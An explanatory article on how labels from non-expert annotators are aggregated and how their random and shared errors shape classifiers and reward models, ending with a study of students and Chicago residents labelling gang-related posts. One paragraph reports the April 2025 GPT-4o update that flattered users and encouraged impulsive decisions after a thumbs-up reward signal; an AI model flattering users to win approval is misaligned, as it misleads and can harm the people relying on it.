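# Labels from underpaid and non-expert annotators, and what AI models learn from them about appropriate behaviour

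## What annotators do and how a model learns from their labels

Developers who build chatbots and content filters need people to label examples of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. People who label examples for training or testing a model are called *annotators*. Some are specialists, but many are students, contractors or crowd workers, who pick up small paid tasks on websites and get little training or supervision. Annotators answer simple questions, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, and much harder ones, such as whether a remark is offensive or a piece of advice is harmful.

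An *item* is one example to be labelled, such as a post, an image or a model's reply. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died last week and that she cannot concentrate at work. The chatbot answers that everybody loses their parents and that she should write a to-do list. A student sees this exchange with the proposed judgement "this reply is appropriate", and clicks "yes" rather than "no". That click is a *confirm-or-not label*, a yes-or-no answer to whether a proposed judgement holds.

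The example is invented, but developers do collect similar judgements. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies to people in serious mental health situations. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 research papers, describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels that a machine has proposed.

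### From the click to the chatbot

Many projects collect several answers per item and then reduce them to one, usually by majority vote. This step is called *aggregation*. If two students click yes and a third clicks no, the training set records only "appropriate". Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public datasets of human preferences hold either one annotator's label per item or a single consensus label. Anyone who trains on such a dataset cannot tell a unanimous item from a split one.

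The simplest model to train on the students' answers is a *classifier*, which assigns an item to a category, here "appropriate" or "inappropriate". For each reply it computes a probability p that the reply is appropriate. A training program compares p with the recorded label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. The standard measure of the gap is −log p when the label is "appropriate" and −log(1 − p) when it is "inappropriate". Training on the student's yes therefore raises p for the to-do-list reply. Because the same internal numbers process every reply, it also tends to raise p for other brisk replies to other unhappy people. Two of the three students answered yes, so the average gap is smallest at p = 2/3 if the developer keeps all three answers, rather than at p = 1 as it is with the majority label alone. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys methods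 that train on such proportions directly. A developer can place the finished classifier between chatbot and user to block replies with a low p, or use p as a score when training the chatbot itself.

For chatbots, developers more often ask for a comparison. A *preference pair* is two replies to one prompt, with a label marking the one an annotator judged better. The student might see the to-do-list reply beside one that opens with condolences. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and this is much of the method's appeal. The label only marks a reply as better than the other, so a cold reply can still be preferred if both are cold. Annotators often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to A or B before training.

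A *reward model* learns from many such judgements to give any reply a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, replies A and B get scores a and b, and the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. If the students mostly preferred the brisk reply, brisk replies score higher, including replies to messages no annotator saw.

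*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot to write replies that a reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model write replies and adjust it according to their scores. Each adjustment makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The student's click therefore slightly changes the scoring rule, which in turn changes what the chatbot tends to write to the grieving user.

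Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks came from ordinary users, not hired annotators, and OpenAI did not measure how much of the change in behaviour came from the clicks alone.

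RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models supply some of the preference labels that people once gave. Lambert writes that nobody outside the AI companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data as part of the training corpus.

### Random error, shared error and disagreement

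Labels can go wrong in different ways, as small changes to the grieving user's item show. Suppose the students now work from a short guide with two rules: a reply to a bereaved user must acknowledge the death, and it must respond to any sign that the user is in danger.

All three students see that the reply "Write a to-do list", with nothing else, ignores the death, but one of them hits the wrong button. The record then holds two noes and a yes, so a majority vote still gives the right label. The yes is a *random error*, a wrong label that is independent of the item's content and of other annotators' mistakes.

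Now suppose the user adds that she just wants to be with her father again, and the chatbot replies that it is sorry for her loss and that work will take her mind off things. The students take her remark for ordinary grief, and all three click yes. A clinician might recognise a hint of suicidal thinking, which the reply does not address. If so, the students have made a *shared error* (also called systematic error or bias), a wrong label that several annotators tend to give to the same kind of item. Adding more students with the same background would not help, because each further yes would only make the label look more reliable.

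In another version the user says nothing of the kind, and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry about your father. He would want you back at your desk." This reply satisfies both rules. Two students find it presumptuous and click no. The third comes from a family that shows affection by being frank, and clicks yes. All three have read the item properly and made no mistakes, but they disagree about how to talk to a bereaved person.

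*Disagreement* means that annotators gave one item different labels, whether the cause was error, unclear instructions, different values or something else. The slip of the finger and the difference over frankness both produce two noes and a yes, so a majority vote treats them alike. The missed hint produces unanimous labels. A developer therefore cannot tell from the votes alone what went wrong, or whether anything did. If the clinician had been one of the three annotators, she would have been outvoted two to one. Xu and Jurgens raise this danger for any complex task on which true experts are in the minority.

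Some researchers would not use the word "disagreement" for cases like the one about frankness. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. Xu and colleagues use "variation" for legitimate differences and "error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce such errors, but they cannot remove legitimate differences in what people want from a condolence.

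*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels behind two collections of preference pairs. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these split pairs and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Sorting the causes required judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately with one another. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that a split vote is a mistake.

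When Zhang and colleagues tested reward models trained with standard methods on pairs of replies that annotators disagreed about, the models favoured one reply about as decisively as they did on pairs where the annotators agreed. RLHF with such a reward model would push a chatbot about as hard towards one side of a contested question as towards the answer to a clear one.

### Why "appropriate" has no answer key

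In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) contrast the question "is there a human face in an image?", which has a correct answer, with "is this piece of text offensive?", which has no universally correct one. Whether a reply is appropriate is a question of the second kind, because the answer depends on what the user needs, what the developer is willing to have its product say, and which harms count for more. Long professional experience reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

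Some labels are worse than others. A label can break a stated rule, as a yes to the bare to-do list does under the students' guide. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for an item, which makes such breaches harder to trace. A label can also rest on a misreading. If a student thought that the father was still alive, the label reflects that mistake rather than an unusual view of grief.

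Annotators can also contradict themselves, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses this to find labelling errors. Annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain their labels in writing. In a second round, they say whether each explanation is valid. A label counts as an error if annotators reject every explanation they wrote for it. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, but this also means the test can't catch mistakes that annotators stand by, as the students who missed the hint of suicidal thinking probably would.

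### Own view or written rule

Labels depend heavily on how annotators interpret the question. "Is this reply appropriate?" could mean "do you find it appropriate?" or "does it meet our standard?" *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls instructions that ask for annotators' own views descriptive and those that ask them to apply rules prescriptive. Descriptive labels work like a survey and suit a researcher who wants to know how opinions differ, while prescriptive labels suit a company that needs a model to follow one policy consistently.

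To see how much the instructions matter, the researchers randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They picked posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech. Kappa, in the last column, measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

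| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Written rule, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Written rule, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

All three groups came from the same crowdsourcing site on the same terms, at least £16 an hour, so neither pay nor recruitment explains the gap. The group with the short definition was told to apply criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did. Röttger and colleagues conclude that they fell back on their own views. A student who gets one line about what "appropriate" means is in much the same position. High agreement shows only that people applied the guidelines in the same way. If the guidelines omit indirect signs of danger, twenty annotators can all miss them.

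The meaning of a split vote also depends on the instruction. When annotators apply a written rule, a split signals that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should find out which. When annotators give their own views, a split may be just what the researcher wanted to record, but it can also come from a careless click. Röttger and colleagues say a survey of such views needs dozens if not hundreds of annotators per item, drawn from the population whose opinions the dataset is meant to capture, so three students would be far too few even for a dataset of student opinion.

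### Who counts as an expert

A developer can check the students' labels against *reference labels*, which come from better-informed people. A bereavement counsellor might label a hundred of the same replies. Researchers are often vague about what "better-informed" means, and it can mean several things. Díaz and Smith (*What Makes An Expert?*, 2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine learning systems that mention experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for who qualified. In one of them, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

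Expertise may mean training in the labelling task, subject knowledge from study or work, or life experience. Someone who has practised with the developer's guide knows which rule covers the to-do-list reply. The counsellor knows what tends to help the bereaved and which remarks should cause alarm, and a person who has recently lost a parent knows how it feels to receive the reply. These people may disagree. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which social work graduate students, trained for the task, labelled items very differently from Chicago residents with ties to the community in question. Reference labels can also be wrong, since the counsellor may misread an item, mislabel it by accident, or never have seen the developer's guide.

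## A panel of three students: a worked example of random and shared errors

Suppose three students use the two-rule guide from the earlier example to label 1,000 chatbot replies to bereaved users as appropriate or inappropriate. The panel and its figures are fictional. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the guide gives every reply one correct label, so differences of taste play no part.

Each student labels a reply correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the other two. The majority is right when all three students are right or when exactly two are:

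0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Three students who are each right 80% of the time therefore produce majority labels that are right 89.6% of the time. Five students reach 94.2% and seven reach 96.7%. This effect, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, is a good reason to pay for several labels per item, but it holds only for random errors.

### When most of the panel misses the same thing

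Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 replies are like the earlier one that offers condolences but ignores a hint of suicidal thinking, and that each student clicks "appropriate" on them with probability 0.8. By the same arithmetic, majority voting raises the error rate on these replies from 80% for a single student to 89.6%.

| Students | Majority right on the 900 ordinary replies | Majority right on the 100 missed hints | Wrong labels in total | Share of wrong labels that are missed hints |
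|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 260 | 31% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 183 | 49% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 146 | 64% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 127 | 76% |

Each pair of students the developer adds lowers the total number of errors but makes the labels on the missed hints worse. The dataset seems to improve, while the remaining errors become concentrated in the replies where a mistake could do the most harm.

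A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the student panel that share is 10%, and no number of students can push the error rate below it. If the hints merely made the task harder, so that each student was right 60% of the time, a large enough panel would still get those cases right. *Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent voters a panel of n is equivalent to, judged by how much the vote share varies: n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between two voters' errors. For the students γ is about 0.17, so three of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than six.

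Measuring how often the students agree would not reveal the problem. On an ordinary reply, two students are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. On a missed hint, they are both wrong with probability 0.64 and both right with probability 0.04, so they again agree 68% of the time. All three agree on 52% of replies of either kind. A developer who kept only the unanimous replies might expect 98.5% of those labels to be right, which would be correct if all errors were independent, but only 88.8% would be right.

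The two agreement rates match only because the example uses 0.8 for both kinds of reply. If each student missed the hint 60% of the time, two students would agree on just 52% of such replies, and someone might notice the low figure. If each missed it 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of those replies, and their labels would look like the most reliable in the dataset.

A unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a split vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives this for committees whose members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 replies are appropriate and 400 are plainly inappropriate, with each student still right 80% of the time on both, and each student approves the 100 missed hints with probability 0.95. A reply with three yeses is then appropriate 74%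 of the time, and a reply with two yeses and a no is appropriate 79% of the time. The students rarely split over a missed hint, so a split vote makes a missed hint less likely.

Real panels are closer to independence on some tasks than on others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges voting on 1,000 items were worth about two independent votes. Human workers came much closer to independence on a simpler task. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers sorted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers labelled each image, for a base payment of three cents per ten images plus possible bonuses.

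Single labels were wrong about 18% of the time, close to the students' 20%, and a majority vote cut this to 9.03%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on at most about 8.3% of images, so voting worked nearly as well as it could. Some errors were still shared. The published figures imply that all three workers chose the same wrong category for about 240 images, while independent mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong categories would have produced three or four such images. The workers' mistakes were not spread evenly. For example, they confused trucks with automobiles far more often than with animals.

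### What a model learns from students who confirm too readily

So far the ordinary errors have gone equally in both directions. Suppose instead that the students tend to click yes, confirming 30% of the inappropriate replies (rate a) and rejecting only 5% of the appropriate ones (rate b).

A classifier trained on the clicks has no access to the correct labels. It learns how often students confirm replies of a given sort. Let p now stand for the true probability that a reply of that sort is appropriate. Students confirm an appropriate reply with probability 1 − b and an inappropriate one with probability a, so

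P(confirm) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With the students' rates this is 0.30 + 0.65p. A developer who lets a reply through whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.5 is really letting through every sort of reply for which p exceeds

(0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31.

A type of reply that is inappropriate two times out of three would pass. If a reached 0.5, the threshold would fall to zero and almost every reply would pass.

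When a and b are equal and both below 0.5, the threshold stays at 0.5. If a = b = 0.20, P(confirm) is 0.2 + 0.6p. The classifier's output then runs only from 0.2 to 0.8, but each sort of reply stays on the correct side of the threshold. The total number of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the damage. On a set with equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate replies, the students who tend to say yes are wrong 17.5% of the time and the balanced students 20%, but only the first group shifts the threshold. A majority vote partly corrects this. If three students who tend to say yes err independently, the majority confirms 21.6% of inappropriate replies and rejects 0.7% of appropriate ones, and the threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.37.

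*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the threshold formula and derives a remedy. The developer can raise the cut-off on the classifier's output from 0.5 to (1 + a − b)/2, here 0.625, which is the value of P(confirm) when p is 0.5. Weighting each "no" against each "yes" in the ratio 0.625 to 0.375 during training has the same effect. The developer needn't know a and b exactly, because they can find a good weight by trying several on held-out data.

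These results assume that the students err independently from one item to the next, that the rate a is the same for every inappropriate reply and b the same for every appropriate one, and that a + b is less than 1. They also assume that the classifier has enough examples and flexibility to learn P(confirm) accurately.

The missed hints violate the assumption that a is constant. Students confirm them 80% of the time, which is above even the corrected cut-off of 0.625, so the classifier would still approve them. Raising the cut-off past 0.8 would block them, but it would also block every ordinary sort of reply with p below about 0.77.

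### Uniform noise

Researchers usually study wrong labels by taking a good dataset and replacing a random share of its labels. They call the errors uniform noise if every item is equally likely to be mislabelled and every wrong category is equally likely to be used. Models tolerate a lot of it. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort news stories into four topics. With 70% of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell by only about 10%. Even then, 30% of the stories on a given topic have the correct label and about 23% have each wrong one, so the correct label is still the most common.

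Random errors do more damage to yes-or-no labels, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. If half the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports accuracy at lower rates of flipping, for three language models trained on reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
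|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points here may be due to chance. The drop at 40% is much larger and appears in all three models. This fits the formula. When a = b = 0.4, P(confirm) ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, so a model needs many more examples to tell the two ends apart.

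Where the errors fall can matter as much as how many there are. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small model to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. After training on 2,818 clean examples, it got 86.9% of test items right. Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, and random errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Changing 20% of the labels by always replacing a given answer with the wrong answer that models most often confuse with it reduced accuracy by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an AI model wrote all the original labels. The researchers also used the test items to help pick the confusable answers, which may exaggerate the difference.

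### Errors that people make

People's mistakes cluster on certain wrong answers and also depend on the individual item. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) uses 502,310 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro, which has 5,692 product categories. Users had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and human experts supplied the correct ones. The researchers trained the same model on several versions of the labels and tested it against the correct labels.

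| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All correct | 74.9% |
| 15% uniform noise | 72.0% |
| 15% swapped between categories that a model tends to confuse | 70.8% |
| 15% real mistakes by users | 63.7% |

Swapping easily confused categories therefore caused only about a third as much damage as the real mistakes. Real mistakes can make the wrong label more common than the right one. Users often list safety shoes as ankle boots or derby shoes, for example, and a model trained on those listings has no way to detect that the common label is wrong. The model predicted the user's wrong category for up to 70% of the misfiled products it had not seen in training. After training on uniform noise, it almost never predicted the random wrong category, because random errors contain no pattern that carries over to new items.

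Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the products. They took the misfiled ones from customer complaints and staff clean-ups, and the correctly listed ones from the most popular items, so the two groups may differ in more than their labels.

CIFAR-10 allows a closer comparison because its real and artificial errors involve the same photographs. Wei and colleagues made artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of categories as the workers' labels, but placed the errors on random images within a category. Standard training on the workers' majority labels gave 87.8% accuracy, 4.4 points less than training on the matching artificial labels. When the researchers used a wrong label for every image that had received one, the gap grew to 9 points. The gap was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. One specialised training method did slightly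 better with the human errors on CIFAR-10.

Other specialised methods nearly removed the damage on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like cats and trucks. Divide-Mix, which sets aside labels that are probably wrong but still learns from the images, reached 95.0% with the majority labels, more than standard training achieved with correct ones. On the marketplace data, however, Rączkowska and colleagues tried nine such methods, and none improved accuracy by more than a few hundredths of a point. CIFAR-10 with the workers' labels remains a common test, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) is one recent study that uses it to represent human error.

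Expert annotators' errors also follow patterns. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) used news sentences in which annotators had marked the names of people, places and organisations. It scored models by F1, which rises when a model finds more of the names and marks fewer things wrongly. A model trained on clean labels scored 94.0. Training on the original expert labels, of which 5.5% were wrong, gave 89.8, while a similar amount of simulated error gave 93.7. Averaged over six sources of error, real mistakes lowered F1 by 2.5 points more than simulated ones. Only the labels produced by automatic rules and name lists did less harm than their simulated counterpart.

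The same dataset has labels from 47 crowd workers. After a majority vote, the error level was 36.6%, and most of the errors were names that the vote had left unmarked. Merdjanovska and colleagues also calculated that the error level would still be 15.3% if the correct label were chosen whenever at least one worker had given it. No worker had given the correct label for the remaining errors, so no rule for combining their votes could have found it.

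Stopping training early, a common defence against wrong labels, also works less well when the errors are human. With simulated errors, a model first learns the general pattern and only later memorises the wrong labels, so there is a good moment to stop. Merdjanovska and colleagues found no such moment with real errors, because the model fitted the wrong labels from the beginning. Using correct test labels to choose the best stopping point raised the average score by less than a point.

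Zhu and colleagues saw a related effect with labels made by a program. It assigned topics to news in Hausa, a West African language, by looking for listed words, such as the names of African countries. About half of the labels were wrong, and BERT's performance fell by up to 35%, far more than with 70% uniform noise. During training, BERT was much worse at separating wrong labels from right ones than it was with random errors. The harm seems to come from the link between the errors and the text, whether a person or a program made them.

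Recent work with AI labellers suggests the same. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares a model with the AI system that labelled its training data. About 79% of the names the trained model missed were in places where the AI labeller had also made an error. Some of those names may be hard for any system, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model learned every one of those mistakes from the labels. For names the model found but assigned to the wrong type, the overlap was only 55%.

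A developer can try to reduce the effect of annotators' errors by working out which annotators are reliable and trusting them more. *REALM* (2026) tests such a method on simulated annotators. For its medium-sized model, accuracy rose by 10.5 points when the annotators' errors were uniform but by 5.1 points when each annotator was wrong in a consistent way. The student panel is a harder case still, because all three students tend to miss the same hints. A fourth student who noticed the hints would often disagree with the majority, and could be rated unreliable as a result.

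### Testing a model on labels with the same errors

A developer who tests the classifier on more labels from the same students will not discover the problem. The majority also approves 89.6% of the missed hints in the test set, so the developer would count the classifier as correct whenever it approved those.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured this effect on tweets in which seventeen experts, and later crowd workers, had labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The crowd's majority vote differed from the experts' label on 20.5% of words. A model trained on the crowd's labels scored 89.3% against crowd labels and 82.0% against the experts'.

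The researchers also varied the share of wrong labels from zero to 20%. With uniform noise, the model's accuracy against expert labels stayed high throughout. When the errors were the crowd's own, accuracy fell steadily as their share grew, while the score against the crowd's labels appeared to rise because the model was getting better at predicting them. Grammar has fairly settled answers, unlike appropriateness, so the researchers could use expert labels to distinguish this from real improvement.

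### Adding a small set of better labels

Suppose a bereavement counsellor can relabel a small part of the students' data. One option is to train the model on all the data, then a little longer on the counsellor's labels alone. In the news experiment, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that adding a second stage like this with correct labels raised the score of the model trained on the crowd's majority labels from 70.5 to 81.7.

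Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, tried several ways of mixing good and bad labels for toxicity, a question closer to appropriateness. Their data came from Civil Comments, a collection of almost two million online comments that people had voted toxic or not, usually with four or six votes each. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments and called these clean. For another 878,620 comments, they replaced the human labels with the output of models they had only partly trained to imitate the annotators. These noisy labels were less accurate and more biased against comments that mention certain groups, such as religious or sexual minorities.

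The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one. Training on the 46,232 clean human labels alone gave 94.2% to 94.3%, as did training on all the labels without distinguishing between them. Training on everything and then continuing on the clean labels did best, at 94.9%. One method tried to correct for fixed rates of confusion between toxic and non-toxic, much like a and b in the student example, but after the extra training on clean labels it did no better than the simpler methods. With noisy labels of somewhat higher quality, the benefit of the extra training shrank from 0.6 points to 0.1.

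The second stage did little about bias. Nanda and colleagues took pairs of non-toxic comments, one that mentioned a particular group and one that didn't, and checked which one the classifier scored as more toxic. An unbiased classifier would pick the comment about the group 50% of the time. Every classifier picked it between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, and the one trained only on clean labels was slightly less biased than the rest. Models produced the noisy labels, so the experiment only approximates the effect of careless human annotators. But the clean labels were ordinary people's votes and had biases of their own, so further training on them could not correct a bias that was also in the noisy labels.

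## Social work students and Chicago residents label the same posts

To find the errors that students share, a developer needs labels from people who know things the students don't. For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had two social work graduate students and two Chicago residents label the same 1,851 Twitter posts, all with images. The posts came from 173 people in one social network who had suggested on Twitter that they had ties to a Chicago gang.

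The labels were for a detection system described in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018). Violence outreach workers had approached the researchers about a system that could flag relevant posts to help them prevent violence. Annotators saw each post's text and image with a link to the original, and could tick any of three boxes. "Aggression" meant an insult, a threat, a mention of physical violence or a plan for retaliation. "Loss" meant grief, trauma, or the death or imprisonment of someone close. "Substance use" meant any drug except alcohol and cigarettes.

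A local violence prevention organisation picked the two residents for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for the organisation. The researchers showed them how to use the software but did not teach them what counted as aggression, loss or substance use, because they wanted to learn that from the residents. The residents took about two days to label all the posts.

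The students had much more preparation. Both were women in their early twenties with experience in fields such as criminal justice and youth work. They first learned about the neighbourhoods, the gangs' rivalries and the local history of violence, partly from what residents had told the researchers. The researchers then explained the annotator's role, including questions of privacy and race, and taught them to note their first reading of a post, then look into its context, its author, the author's friends and the community before choosing a label. The students spent a week reading the profiles and posts of twenty of the users. They then labelled 100 practice posts, and an experienced annotator checked their labels for mistakes.

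Supervision continued during the main work. According to Blandfort and colleagues, an expert annotator reviewed the labels every week and then met the annotators to discuss problems and correct recurring mistakes. Few crowd workers get this much supervision, so carelessness is unlikely to explain what the students missed.

### The gap on aggression

The first four rows below give the share of posts on which each annotator ticked a box. The last three give rank correlations, where 0 means two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

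| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Resident 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Resident 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Correlation between students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between residents | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the groups | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The groups largely agreed on loss and substance use. On aggression, even the resident who used the label less often applied it nearly three times as often as the student who used it more. Patton and colleagues also compared the two groups, counting a post as aggressive for a group if either member had labelled it so. The groups disagreed on 19% of posts, and in about 95% of those cases, or roughly 330 posts, only the residents had seen aggression.

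The students disagreed with each other about aggression on 5.7% of posts and the residents on 13.4%, so a developer who looked only at agreement rates would have preferred the students. But nearly all of the students' agreement was on posts where neither ticked aggression. The published percentages imply that both students ticked it on about 20 posts, and only one did on about 105. For the residents, the figures were about 190 and 250. When one student ticked aggression, the other usually didn't, which is why their correlation is so low. More than half of the posts the students disagreed on showed a handgun.

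### What the residents recognised

A researcher interviewed the residents about 60 posts on which the annotators had disagreed. Some of their answers relied on facts that nobody could work out from the picture alone. One resident recognised a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home, and so labelled the post as loss. Both residents recognised a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. Both also thought a photograph of people queuing outside a house suggested drug sales. Blandfort and colleagues report that the most common reason for disagreement was that the residents knew of someone in the image.

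Hand gestures produced the clearest pattern in the aggression labels. They appeared in 572 of the images, and the groups disagreed about aggression on 42% of those posts. The residents could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect for that gang. Their knowledge sometimes made a post look less aggressive to them. The students took a raised middle finger as disrespectful, while the residents considered it neutral.

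The students did not noticeably disagree over hand gestures, and a gesture in the image did not significantly change how likely either student was to tick aggression. The students' labels alone would have given no reason to suspect that gestures mattered. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed this either. Extra students with the same training would tend to leave the same boxes empty, like the panel of three that missed hints of suicidal thinking.

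The students also misread some things in the other direction. When the groups disagreed about substance use in an image showing a joint, the students had applied the label and the residents had not in about 95% of cases. The students were also confused by "asl", which in these posts is a phonetic spelling of "as hell".

Once residents have labelled some posts, a developer can use those labels to direct them to other posts where they are most likely to change the label. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which posts the groups would disagree about, using a list of what each image showed, such as guns, gestures or money. After 50 posts, the model scored an F1 of about 0.55, against about 0.25 for a baseline that ignored the content. However, the list had no entry for things like handmade prison cards.

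### Testing the explanation

Each group had only two people, so personal habits could account for part of the gap, although the obvious explanation is that the residents understood the posts and the students didn't. Patton and colleagues give 99% confidence intervals, and those for aggression don't overlap between the groups, with no student above 6.1% and no resident below 11.4%. But these intervals account only for chance in the choice of posts. Two other residents might have labelled the posts differently, and the two in the study differed considerably from each other.

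The residents admitted to some misclicks, which may reflect how fast they worked, but misclicks can't explain most of the gap. If the residents had ticked aggression at random, each at their own rate, their ticks would have coincided on about 50 posts, but they coincided on about 190.

The researchers treated the residents' knowledge of their community as expertise and did not check the labels against an outside measure, such as whether a fight followed. Some of the students' labels still look like plain mistakes. "Asl" has a meaning in these posts, and so does a gang sign thrown down. The project's definition of aggression includes insults, so a student who missed such a sign misapplied the definition, and if both students missed it, they made the same error. When everyone understood a post but disagreed about whether its content was serious enough, the disagreement should not be called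 an error.

The two groups also had different reasons to worry about being wrong. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents may have readily labelled posts as aggressive because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have been reluctant to use the label for fear of adding to stereotypes about young Black people. That fear has some basis. The researchers cite a New York case in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

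Two annotators can interpret a post identically and still label it differently because they worry about different mistakes. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that a gesture is a threat. An annotator who considers a missed threat *k* times as bad as a false alarm should label the gesture a threat whenever the chance exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If the first annotator considers a missed threat nine times as bad (*k* = 9), the cut-off is 10% and they apply the label, while the second, who considers the two mistakes equally bad (*k* = 1), has a cut-off of 50% and doesn't apply it.

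Caution of this kind would make the residents tick more boxes in general, but it doesn't explain why they saw less aggression than the students in a middle finger. Knowledge must therefore account for at least some of the difference, though it is hard to say how much. The students ticked aggression only about 54 and 89 times, so the statistical test could easily have missed a modest effect of gestures on their labels.

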